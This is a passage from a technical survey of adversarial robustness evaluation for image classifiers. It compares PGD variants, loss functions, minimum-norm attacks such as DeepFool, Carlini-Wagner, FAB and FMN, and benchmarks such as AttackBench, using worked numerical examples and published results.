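Lee and Chandrakasan tested a small CIFAR-10 network trained without any defence. At a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 19.5% under FGSM, 29.8% under FGSM with a random start, and 2.6% under PGD. The random-start version typically moves only half the budget after its random shift, which may be why it lowered accuracy less than plain FGSM.

### Auto-PGD

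Large steps in PGD explore the region but overshoot peaks, while small steps may never get far from the start. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss under fixed-step PGD levelled off after a few steps, usually below what a better search could reach. Their Auto-PGD, part of the AutoAttack ensemble, adjusts the step size during the run, so the evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

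Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole region at once. Each update also carries over some of the previous movement, a device called momentum. The attack first computes the ordinary PGD point, z, and then sets

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + 0.75 (z − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_(k−1)) ).

The attack decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve its step size. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time before it begins to refine. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step size at that checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

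Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 published defences. When all the attacks maximised cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 defences. Most of the defences on which it did worse had misleading gradients, and the largest fixed step worked best on those.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their tests on seven networks, fixed-step PGD found more errors than Auto-PGD on five. But at least one of their Auto-PGD figures looks wrong. For a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, they report 62.0% accuracy under fixed-step PGD and 69.35% under Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five restarts. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, got 61.73%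 for the same network with the same loss, the same budget and only 100 steps. A longer run should not find so many fewer errors, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely than a weakness of Auto-PGD.

### Why the highest loss may not be an error

Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can miss an error. Suppose that the first of three classes is the true one and that an allowed region contains two points with these probabilities:

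| Point | Probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | correct | 0.92 |
| Q | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | wrong | 0.80 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, which is lower at P than at Q. The prediction also depends on how the other two classes share the remaining probability. At P they split it evenly, so the true class still has the highest probability. At Q one of them gets nearly all of it and overtakes the true class. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects P and misses the error at Q.

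The range of losses that could come from either a correct or a wrong prediction grows with the number of classes, K. If the prediction is correct, p_y is at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. If it is wrong, p_y is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. For two classes these limits coincide, so the range disappears. It runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes, and from 0.69 to 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

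Robey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different aims of training and attacking. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 error, so minimising it during training also limits the error, but maximising it during an attack does not guarantee that the error will increase.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this in a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on adversarial examples. They examined the ten failed PGD attacks that had raised the loss most. In these, the probability was spread over several classes with none clearly ahead, much like at point P. Some failed attacks had raised the loss as much as successful ones.

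Attacking the network with 21 other losses as well as cross-entropy reduced the share of images that survived every attack from 61.9% to 56.5%, at an L∞ budget of 0.024. The mismatch may not explain the whole drop, because the extra losses also raised the number of attacks on each image from 5 to 110.

Because of this mismatch, measured robustness also depends on which point the attack returns. Suppose a PGD run passes through Q and ends at P. The evaluator counts the error at Q if the run stops at the first misclassified point, but counts the input as robust if the run returns the last point or the one with the highest loss. Auto-PGD's published pseudocode returns the highest-loss point, and Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD implementations in three popular software libraries did not check for misclassification during the run. There is little reason not to check when measuring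 robust accuracy, since the attack already computes the logits at nearly every point.

### Margin, logit-ratio and targeted losses

A direct remedy is to maximise the negative of the margin. This margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is

−z_y + max over i ≠ y of z_i.

The margin loss is positive exactly when the input is misclassified. A difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities, so the margin loss is log(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 at P and log(0.50/0.45) = 0.11 at Q. It therefore correctly ranks Q, which is misclassified, above P, which is not.

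The margin loss changes with the scale of the logits. If a developer multiplies every logit by ten, no prediction changes but the margin loss is ten times as large. Croce and Hein proposed a logit-ratio loss to avoid this:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_first − z_third),

where z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits. It is between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and positive for a wrong one. At P it is −1, because the second and third classes tie, and at Q it is 0.05. The loss needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the two-input example.

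The next table gives average robust accuracy over the 43 defences. The fixed-step column shows results for PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the version of PGD that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Logit ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered the average by more than four points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two. A few defences on which cross-entropy fails badly account for part of the larger drop, so the typical difference between losses is smaller.

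Both new losses still have a weakness in the term for the highest-scoring wrong class. At each step, the attack raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently highest. That class may be unable to overtake the true class anywhere in the region, while another that starts lower could.

A targeted loss avoids this by fixing one wrong class t and maximising z_t − z_y, and the evaluator runs a separate attack for each wrong class. Robey and colleagues justify this by observing that an error exists in the region if and only if some point x′ and some wrong class j give z_j − z_y > 0. The evaluator can therefore find the highest value for each class separately and keep the largest. If that value is positive, the point that gives it is an error; otherwise the region contains none. This reformulation is exact, unlike the switch to cross-entropy. In practice, a gradient search may not reach the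 true maximum for each class, so failing to find an error does not prove that none exists.

The paper's attack, BETA (best targeted attack), uses this procedure with an ordinary optimiser. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, 30 steps per class gave robust accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's. Auto-PGD with a targeted logit-ratio loss did as well as BETA or very slightly better on all nine, so the benefit seems to come more from attacking each class separately than from using the margin instead of the ratio.

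Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared the losses directly in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, using 20-step PGD on adversarially trained networks. The figures are attack success rates.

| Data set | Cross-entropy | Margin | Targeted margin, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.27% | 49.13% | 51.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60% | 74.55% | 76.52% |
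| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.89% | 45.08% | 47.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 78.78% | 81.19% | 82.97% |

The targeted attack was the strongest on every data set, but it also had many more attempts, nine per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. To reduce computing time, Gao and colleagues attack only the few wrong classes with the highest logits, in order, and stop when one succeeds. This saved 76% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on CIFAR-100.

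They also tried seven ways of scaling the logits in the targeted loss, including Croce and Hein's ratio, and found the most errors with no scaling. But scaling matters most when the logits are unusually large or small, and the test used a network with ordinary logits, so the result doesn't refute the case for a ratio.

### How large logits remove the gradient

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

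∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i ∇z_i.

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every weight is tiny. In exact arithmetic, tiny weights would not weaken an L∞ attack, because the sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full step. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so the whole gradient can round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the step then leaves the input unchanged.

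In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so the weight on the true class becomes zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes this as a bug in standard implementations, because the true class's gradient rounds to zero while the other classes' gradients do not, and the gradients no longer sum to zero as they should. An attack can then still raise the wrong classes' logits, but it has no gradient for lowering the true class's logit. At margins of roughly 90 to 100, the other weights also round to zero. The cat picture from the first section had a margin of 0.8, so multiplying its logits by 100 would raise the margin to 80 without changing the prediction.

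Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss against each version. Division by a positive constant changes no prediction, so all four versions have the same true robustness. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much lower and more accurate robustness estimate.

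Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same defence in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Its accuracy was 79.12% when PGD maximised cross-entropy and 40.07% when PGD maximised the margin loss, with the same number of steps and step sizes. Changing only the loss therefore lowered measured accuracy by 39 points, which is nearly all of the gap between PGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack, which gave 39.77%.

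Lee and Chandrakasan found this problem even in ordinary networks with no unusual defence, especially those trained without a penalty on large weights. When PGD failed on an image, they tried again with a loss that targeted the second most likely class. At a budget of 4/255, this reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 6.3% to 0.1% under PGD, and from 28.7% to 9.9% under FGSM.

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before every step. An earlier version of their method divides all the logits by the gap between the top two, which sets that gap to 1. The 2025 version calculates the scale that maximises the most important part of the gradient relative to rounding error. With two classes, this scale makes the gap about 1.28. Their general formula is not quite a solution, because it treats two sums as constants when both depend on the scale.

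This matters little in practice, since the calculated scale improved on the simple one by less than 0.2 points on every network tested. But rescaling itself helped a great deal. On 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks attacked in L∞, 100 steps with the new loss came within 0.4 points of the published figure for AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps. On the remaining network, trained with MMA, the new loss gave 47.05% against AutoAttack's 39.76%, so something other than rounding must also weaken attacks there.

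### One attack, four losses and 19 networks

Schwinn and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with four losses on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, using 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. The losses were cross-entropy, the margin loss, the logit ratio and a new loss called Jitter. Jitter rescales the logits to a fixed range, applies softmax, adds random noise and measures how far the result is from full confidence in the true class. The noise leads the attack to try more of the wrong classes. The table shows accuracy under attack for five of the networks, named after their developers.

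| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Logit ratio | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa (very large logits) | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Jin and Rinard (logits near zero) | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Pang (logits near zero) | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Ding (very confident predictions) | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
| Carmon (ordinary logits) | 61.73% | 60.61% | 60.88% | 60.08% |

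Very small logits can weaken an attack as much as very large ones. When all the logits are close to zero, softmax gives every class nearly the same probability, and Schwinn and colleagues point out that the loss then changes very little from step to step. The gradient formula suggests that the attack also pushes up every wrong class at once, because the weights p_i are all about equal, instead of concentrating on one that could become the prediction. Rescaling the logits alone cut the accuracy of Jin and Rinard's network under the cross-entropy attack from 52% to 18%. An attack using Jitter with 200 steps and five restarts cut it to 1%.

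Among the three older losses, the margin loss found the most errors on 12 networks, cross-entropy on four and the logit ratio on three. Yu and colleagues saw a similar split, with cross-entropy beating the margin loss on three of their 15 CIFAR-10 networks. Jitter was the strongest loss on all 19 networks in the first comparison, usually by less than a point. Schwinn and colleagues gave it some advantage by tuning the amount of noise separately for each network on a batch of 100 images.

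These results don't show that one loss is right for every network. Salvatore and colleagues note that evaluators still typically run PGD on cross-entropy or the margin loss. On most of these networks, that would give a result within two or three points of the one from the strongest loss tested, but on a few it would be wrong by tens of points.

### How many steps an attack needs

Adversarial logit pairing is the best-known example of a defence tested with too few attack steps. It trains a network to give similar logits to an image and an adversarial version of that image. Kannan and colleagues proposed it in 2018 and reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 16/255, against attacks that targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

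Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the networks released by the developers of adversarial logit pairing, using the developers' evaluation code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. With any wrong class allowed, accuracy was 0.1%.

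Plots of the loss around individual images showed that the defence sometimes made the loss surface lower and bumpier near the starting input, so the attack raised the loss more slowly and needed the extra steps to cause an error. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released networks were not robust, but leaves the published figures unconfirmed.

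Ordinary training choices can slow an attack in the same way. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights and attacked it with an L2 budget of 0.5. Its accuracy was 7.1% after five steps of PGD, compared with 0.1% for a network trained without the penalty, but fell below 0.1% after 100 steps. An evaluator who used five steps would have concluded that the penalty made the network more robust.

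An attack's loss can stop rising before it reaches the highest value possible within the budget. In Durgule (2026), *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the average loss levelled off within 20 steps for three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Durgule takes this as a sign that 20 steps were enough. Croce and Hein's experiments suggest more caution, because the loss under fixed-step PGD often levelled off while Auto-PGD went on to find a higher loss.

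Durgule also argues that loss curves cannot distinguish a robust network from a weaker one, but the comparison offered as evidence does not show this. Two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, though their robust accuracies were 8% and 68%. Those accuracies were measured at a budget of 0.2, while the curves are for a budget of 0.1. At 0.1, the accuracies were 73% and 75%, so one would expect the curves to be similar. The argument may still be right, because cross-entropy tracks errors only loosely.

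On most networks, PGD finds nearly all its errors quickly. Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 robust networks with up to 1,000 steps per image. Successful attacks typically took two or three steps, while failed ones often ended up jumping between the same few points on the edge of the allowed region. This happens when the gradient points out of the region and successive steps overshoot the best point on the edge in opposite directions.

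Each step of fixed-step PGD without momentum depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path forever. The evaluator can stop there without changing the result. Doing so cut the total number of steps by about 90% or more on eight of the networks, but by less than 2% on two others, because the attack seldom returned to an earlier point within 1,000 steps.

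Doldo and colleagues also tried using the saved steps for new random starts. Across seven networks, this lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. For Carmon's network, accuracy fell from 62.02% to 61.92%, well above the 60.08% that Schwinn and colleagues reached in 100 steps by changing the loss.

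## Finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error

The attacks described so far search within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the misclassified point nearest to the starting input. For a starting input x with true class y, the problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ being a valid input.

The size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error on x, written d*(x), is zero if the classifier already gets x wrong. The allowed region contains an error if the budget is larger than d*(x), but not if it is smaller. Whether a budget of exactly d*(x) is enough depends on how the evaluator treats ties. Computing d*(x) is NP-hard, like exact verification. On large networks, an attack returns an error at some distance d(x), which is always at least d*(x).

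### Distances in the two-input example

In the two-input example, the score starts at 0.8 and a perturbation (a, b) changes it by 3a + b. A perturbation of L∞ size r can lower the score by at most 3r + r = 4r, so the score can reach zero at r = 0.8/4 = 0.2. In L2, a perturbation of length r lowers the score most when it points directly against the weights (3, 1), which have length √10. The score then falls by r√10 and reaches zero at r = 0.8/√10 ≈ 0.253. This is why a budget of 0.25 was enough to cause an error in L∞ but not in L2.

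The table adds the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Norm | Nearest boundary point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.8/4 = 0.2 |
| L2 | (−0.24, −0.08) | 0.8/√10 = 0.253 |
| L1 | (−0.267, 0) | 0.8/3 = 0.267 |

The nearest point depends on the norm. The nearest point in L2 is 0.24 away in L∞, so an evaluator who ran an L2 attack and measured its result in L∞ would overestimate the minimum L∞ distance by 20%.

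For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is the margin divided by a measure of the weights' size. That measure is the sum of the absolute weights for L∞ distance, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for L2 and the largest absolute weight for L1.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applied this formula to neural networks. The attack treats the network as linear around the current point and calculates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class. It moves to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recalculates the gradients there and repeats until the prediction changes. It then makes the total perturbation 2% larger, because the steps often end exactly on the boundary.

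On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM. But FGSM used the same perturbation size for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. Most images therefore received a larger perturbation than FGSM needed, so the fivefold difference exaggerates DeepFool's advantage as a search method.

DeepFool stops at the first error it reaches, which need not be the nearest. For a classifier with score 1 − a − 2b², the gradient at the starting input (0, 0) is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves straight to (1, 0), where the score is zero. Its L2 distance estimate is 1, or 1.02 after the final enlargement. The boundary point (0.25, 0.61) is only 0.66 from the start, but DeepFool misses it because the starting gradient is zero in the b direction.

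### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the requirement of an error with a penalty. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, give its objective as

minimise d(x, x′) + c · g(x′),

where d is the distance and g is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds that of a chosen wrong class. Once the chosen class has the highest logit, g is zero. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used a similar trade-off with a general loss such as cross-entropy, as Carlini and Wagner recount.

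The constant c sets the weight given to causing an error relative to distance. In the two-input example, with squared L2 distance, the best perturbation for a small c is (−1.5c, −0.5c), which leaves a score of 0.8 − 5c. With c = 0.1 the score is still 0.3, so the attack finds no error. With c = 0.16 the solution reaches the boundary at (−0.24, −0.08) and stays there for any larger c. On a real network, a large c can make the search give too little weight to distance, and the right value differs between images, so the attack repeats the whole optimisation for several values of c.

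The search for c makes the attack slow. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues allowed it nine rounds of search, with up to 250 steps in each. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ perturbations, it found a median L2 distance of 4.22, while their own attack found 1.23.

### The fast adaptive boundary attack

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept DeepFool's linear estimate but added a pull towards the starting input. Their attack, FAB, repeats these steps:

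1. It treats the network as linear at the current point and picks the wrong class whose estimated boundary is nearest.
2. It finds the point on that boundary nearest to the current point, and the one nearest to the starting input, both within the valid pixel range.
3. It moves to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far so as to cross the boundary.
4. If the new point is misclassified, it records the distance if this is the smallest so far, then moves 10% of the way back to the starting input and continues.

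FAB weights the starting input's projection by the current point's distance to the estimated boundary, divided by the sum of the current point's and starting input's distances to it, up to a set maximum. The weight is therefore small when the current point is near the boundary, where the linear estimate is most reliable. At the end, FAB searches the line between the starting input and the closest error found so far for an even closer one.

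In the curved example, suppose the current point is (1, 0.1). The linear estimate of the boundary there is closest to the starting input at (0.88, 0.35), which is misclassified and only 0.95 from that input. The pull gives this point some weight, which moves the search along the boundary towards the nearest error. However, a search that begins at exactly (0, 0) never leaves the line b = 0, so FAB needs a random restart to benefit from the pull.

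Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect FAB, because the margin and its gradient grow by the same factor and the distance estimate stays the same. FAB therefore still works when the logits are very large, which can stop PGD on cross-entropy. However, it needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

### The fast minimum-norm attack

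Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack is closer to PGD. It takes gradient steps that lower the margin and projects the result back into a region around the starting input, but it also changes the region's size, or budget, as it runs. Until it finds an error, it sets the budget to the current perturbation's size plus the estimated distance to the boundary. In the two-input example, the first L∞ budget is 0.8/4 = 0.2, which is already the correct distance to the boundary.

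After finding the first error, FMN shrinks the budget by a small percentage whenever the current point is misclassified and enlarges it whenever the point is classified correctly. The percentage falls during the run, from 5% or 30% at the start to 0.01% at the end, so the budget settles near the smallest at which the attack can still find an error.

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks with about 1,000 queries per run, tuning the settings separately for each image. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ perturbations, FAB found a median L∞ distance of 0.033 and FMN found 0.032. The differences were much larger in L1. On an MNIST network trained with verification in mind, FAB's median was 109.4 and FMN's was 1.96. No attack was best everywhere. On the same MNIST network, another attack found a median L2 distance of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for FMN.

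They also compared FMN with PGD at a single budget on two undefended ImageNet networks. In L∞, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0% for one network, and both succeeded on 49.0% for the other. PGD may have been at a disadvantage because the budget was 0.0004 and the smallest step size they tried was 0.001. If these are absolute sizes, every step was large enough to cross the whole allowed region.

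### From distances to a robustness curve

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. Once an attack has returned a distance for each of n inputs, the curve needs no further attacks:

ρ(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs with d(x) > ε.

Suppose that five inputs have true L∞ distances of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. The classifier gets the first one wrong without any attack, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 4/255, three inputs have larger distances, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 8/255 it is 40%, and at 14/255 it reaches zero. A loss-maximising attack would need a separate run for each of these budgets.

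An overestimated distance does not affect the whole curve. If the attack finds an error for the third input at 9 instead of 5, the curve shows 60% instead of 40% for budgets from 5/255 up to 9/255, but it is correct at all other budgets. If the attack finds the error at 7, the result at the common budget of 8/255 is still correct. In general, an input wrongly counts as robust only when

d*(x) ≤ ε < d(x).

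The effect on robust accuracy therefore depends on how many inputs have a true distance just below the budget. If measured distances are 4% too long and the budget is 8/255, inputs with true distances between about 7.7/255 and 8/255 are wrongly counted as robust. If robust accuracy falls by four points for each 1/255 increase in the budget in that range, it is overestimated by only about 1.2 points.

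Attacks overestimate robustness by much more when they miss a nearby error altogether. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, tested an MNIST network trained against L∞ perturbations, but measured its robustness in L2. A network with ReLU units is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, so their attack finds the smallest perturbation that causes an error within one region at a time. It chooses the next region by sampling a point near the closest error found so far. It checks up to 500 regions from each of five starting points, which it obtains by moving from training images of other classes towards the test image.

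The table shows robust accuracy on 500 test images. The network's ordinary accuracy was 98.4%.

| L2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Region-by-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 53.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 84.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

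At a budget of 2.0, the best established attack left 53.6% of the images correctly classified, while the region-by-region attack left 3.2%. The gap between them was only 14 percentage points at a budget of 1.0 and 6 at 3.0, so it depends heavily on the budget the evaluator chooses.

The region-by-region attack was not always the strongest. On an MNIST network trained against L2 perturbations, PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.6% at a budget of 2.5, while the region-by-region attack reduced it to 41.6%. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better on average. The large failures of gradient attacks came mainly from using L2 attacks on networks trained against L∞ perturbations.

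### Comparing found distances with exact ones

On very small networks, a solver can find the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex, which either proves that no error exists within a given distance of an input or returns one. They started from the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack and narrowed the range until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001. They tested ten images on an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights, using each of the nine wrong classes as a target.

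With L∞ perturbations, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network. In these cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042, and the true minimum distance averaged 0.038. For a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, the solver finished 81 cases, with averages of 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true minimum. For both networks, the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's distance.

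In many cases the attack missed by more than the average, and the nearest error was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found, because the gradient at first led away from the nearest error. After a small step from the original image towards the nearest error, gradient descent found it, but random steps did not help much. The curved example has the same problem, but with only two inputs, almost any random step reveals the useful direction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random step is unlikely to point the right way.

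The attack measured the improvement from adversarial training more accurately than it measured either network's distances. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the true average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both networks' distances by a similar proportion, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio.

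Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran a much larger comparison on about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine small networks for each data set. They ran seven attacks and then an exact solver, which took about 45,000 hours of processor time in total. The table shows how far the average L∞ distance found by the attacks exceeded the true minimum. For FGSM and PGD, which need a fixed budget, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded.

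| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Nearest error from all seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

PGD was better than DeepFool on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR-10, so the best single attack depends on the network and data. Running seven attacks and keeping the nearest error for each image cut the excess to a few percent on both datasets. Extra computation made less difference. A faster version of the seven attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer and gave an excess of 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

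Marro and Lombardi also found that the attacks' distances were almost perfectly correlated with the true ones, and suggested correcting the estimates with a fitted line. Applying this correction to larger networks would be risky. Their CIFAR-10 networks had between about 2,000 and 18,000 parameters and at most 56% ordinary accuracy. They also excluded the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases that the solver did not finish. The correction could fail badly on a network like the much larger MNIST one that Croce and colleagues attacked, where the established attacks missed most of the nearby errors.

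### AttackBench's optimality index

Without exact distances, an evaluator can still compare an attack with the best result from many others. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, limiting each to the same number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network). The software records the nearest error each attack finds during its run, even if the attack would have returned a more distant one.

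For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances give a combined robustness curve, which is at least as low as that of any single attack. Let ρ be the network's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. Let A be the area under one attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* the area under the combined curve. The attack's local optimality is

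(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack's score on a network is 1 if the attack matches the combined curve and 0 if it finds no errors within ε₀ beyond those the network already makes. The attack's global optimality is its average score over several networks.

To calculate the index for the five inputs from earlier, suppose their true distances are also the best that any attack found. Then ρε₀ is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. The area under a curve equals the average distance if no distance exceeds ε₀, so A* is (0 + 3 + 5 + 9 + 14)/5 = 6.2. If an attack finds the third error at 9 instead of 5, its area is 7.0 and its index is 4.2/5.0 = 0.84. If a second attack finds the third error at 5 but the fourth at 14 instead of 9, its index is 0.80. At a budget of 8/255, the second attack gives the correct robust accuracy of 40%, while the first gives 60%. So an attack with a higher index can give a less accurate result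 at a particular budget.

The index is also sensitive to a few very robust inputs. If the fifth input's distance were 100 instead of 14, the first attack's index would rise from 0.84 to 0.99, although it makes the same mistake. The index is relative to the attacks in the collection, so one of them can score 1 even if all of them miss an error.

### *Adversarial Frontiers* and ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

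In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used the same index to build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks. At each step, it either adds an attack or gives more queries to one already included, choosing whichever raises the average index most per query. They chose the ensembles on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for each network. Each ensemble was limited to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

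They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and gives a result for one budget at a time. To get a curve, they ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. By the optimality index, the L2 ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 held-out networks with 4,000 queries, and the L∞ ensemble did so on 10 with 12,000 queries. Straight lines run above a curve wherever it flattens out, which may have made AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it was. In L∞, most of the differences were only a few tenths of a percentage point, small enough for this to matter.

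Comparing the attacks at the standard budgets avoids this problem. In L2, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks and, with 12,000 queries, left robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. In L∞, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of 13 networks, and AutoAttack left robust accuracy 0.2 points lower on average.

The L2 advantage may not extend to networks trained against L2 perturbations. None of the 13 held-out networks was trained this way. Five of the 17 networks used to choose the ensembles were, and on those the 12,000-query ensemble and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.1 points at the standard budget. The largest improvement among the held-out networks was on an ImageNet network trained against L∞ perturbations, where L2 robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. This fits the MNIST result from Croce and colleagues, in which L2 attacks also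 performed poorly against L∞ training.

### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten perturbation budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking.

For example, Wang and colleagues trained a network against L∞ perturbations, and Maini and colleagues trained one against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, Wang's network had 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and Maini's had 58.9%, but at large enough budgets Maini's network has higher robust accuracy. A leaderboard that only tested at 0.5 would not show this reversal.

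The CIFAR-10 result probably overstates how unstable an ordinary leaderboard is. Some of the 20 networks were trained against L0 perturbations, which change only a few pixels, and others against L1, L2 or L∞ perturbations. Such different training makes curves of different shapes more likely. In L∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of curves cross beyond the standard budget, so most of the ImageNet changes probably occurred at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unmodified images has more influence.

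The proposed defence optimality index ranks networks without requiring a choice of budget. Its reference is the robustness curve for the largest distance that any of the networks achieved on each image. A network's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the reference curve. In L2, Maini's network scores 60.4% and Wang's 59.5%, so the 12-point difference at the standard budget becomes a 0.9-point lead for Maini's.

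### One budget or the whole curve

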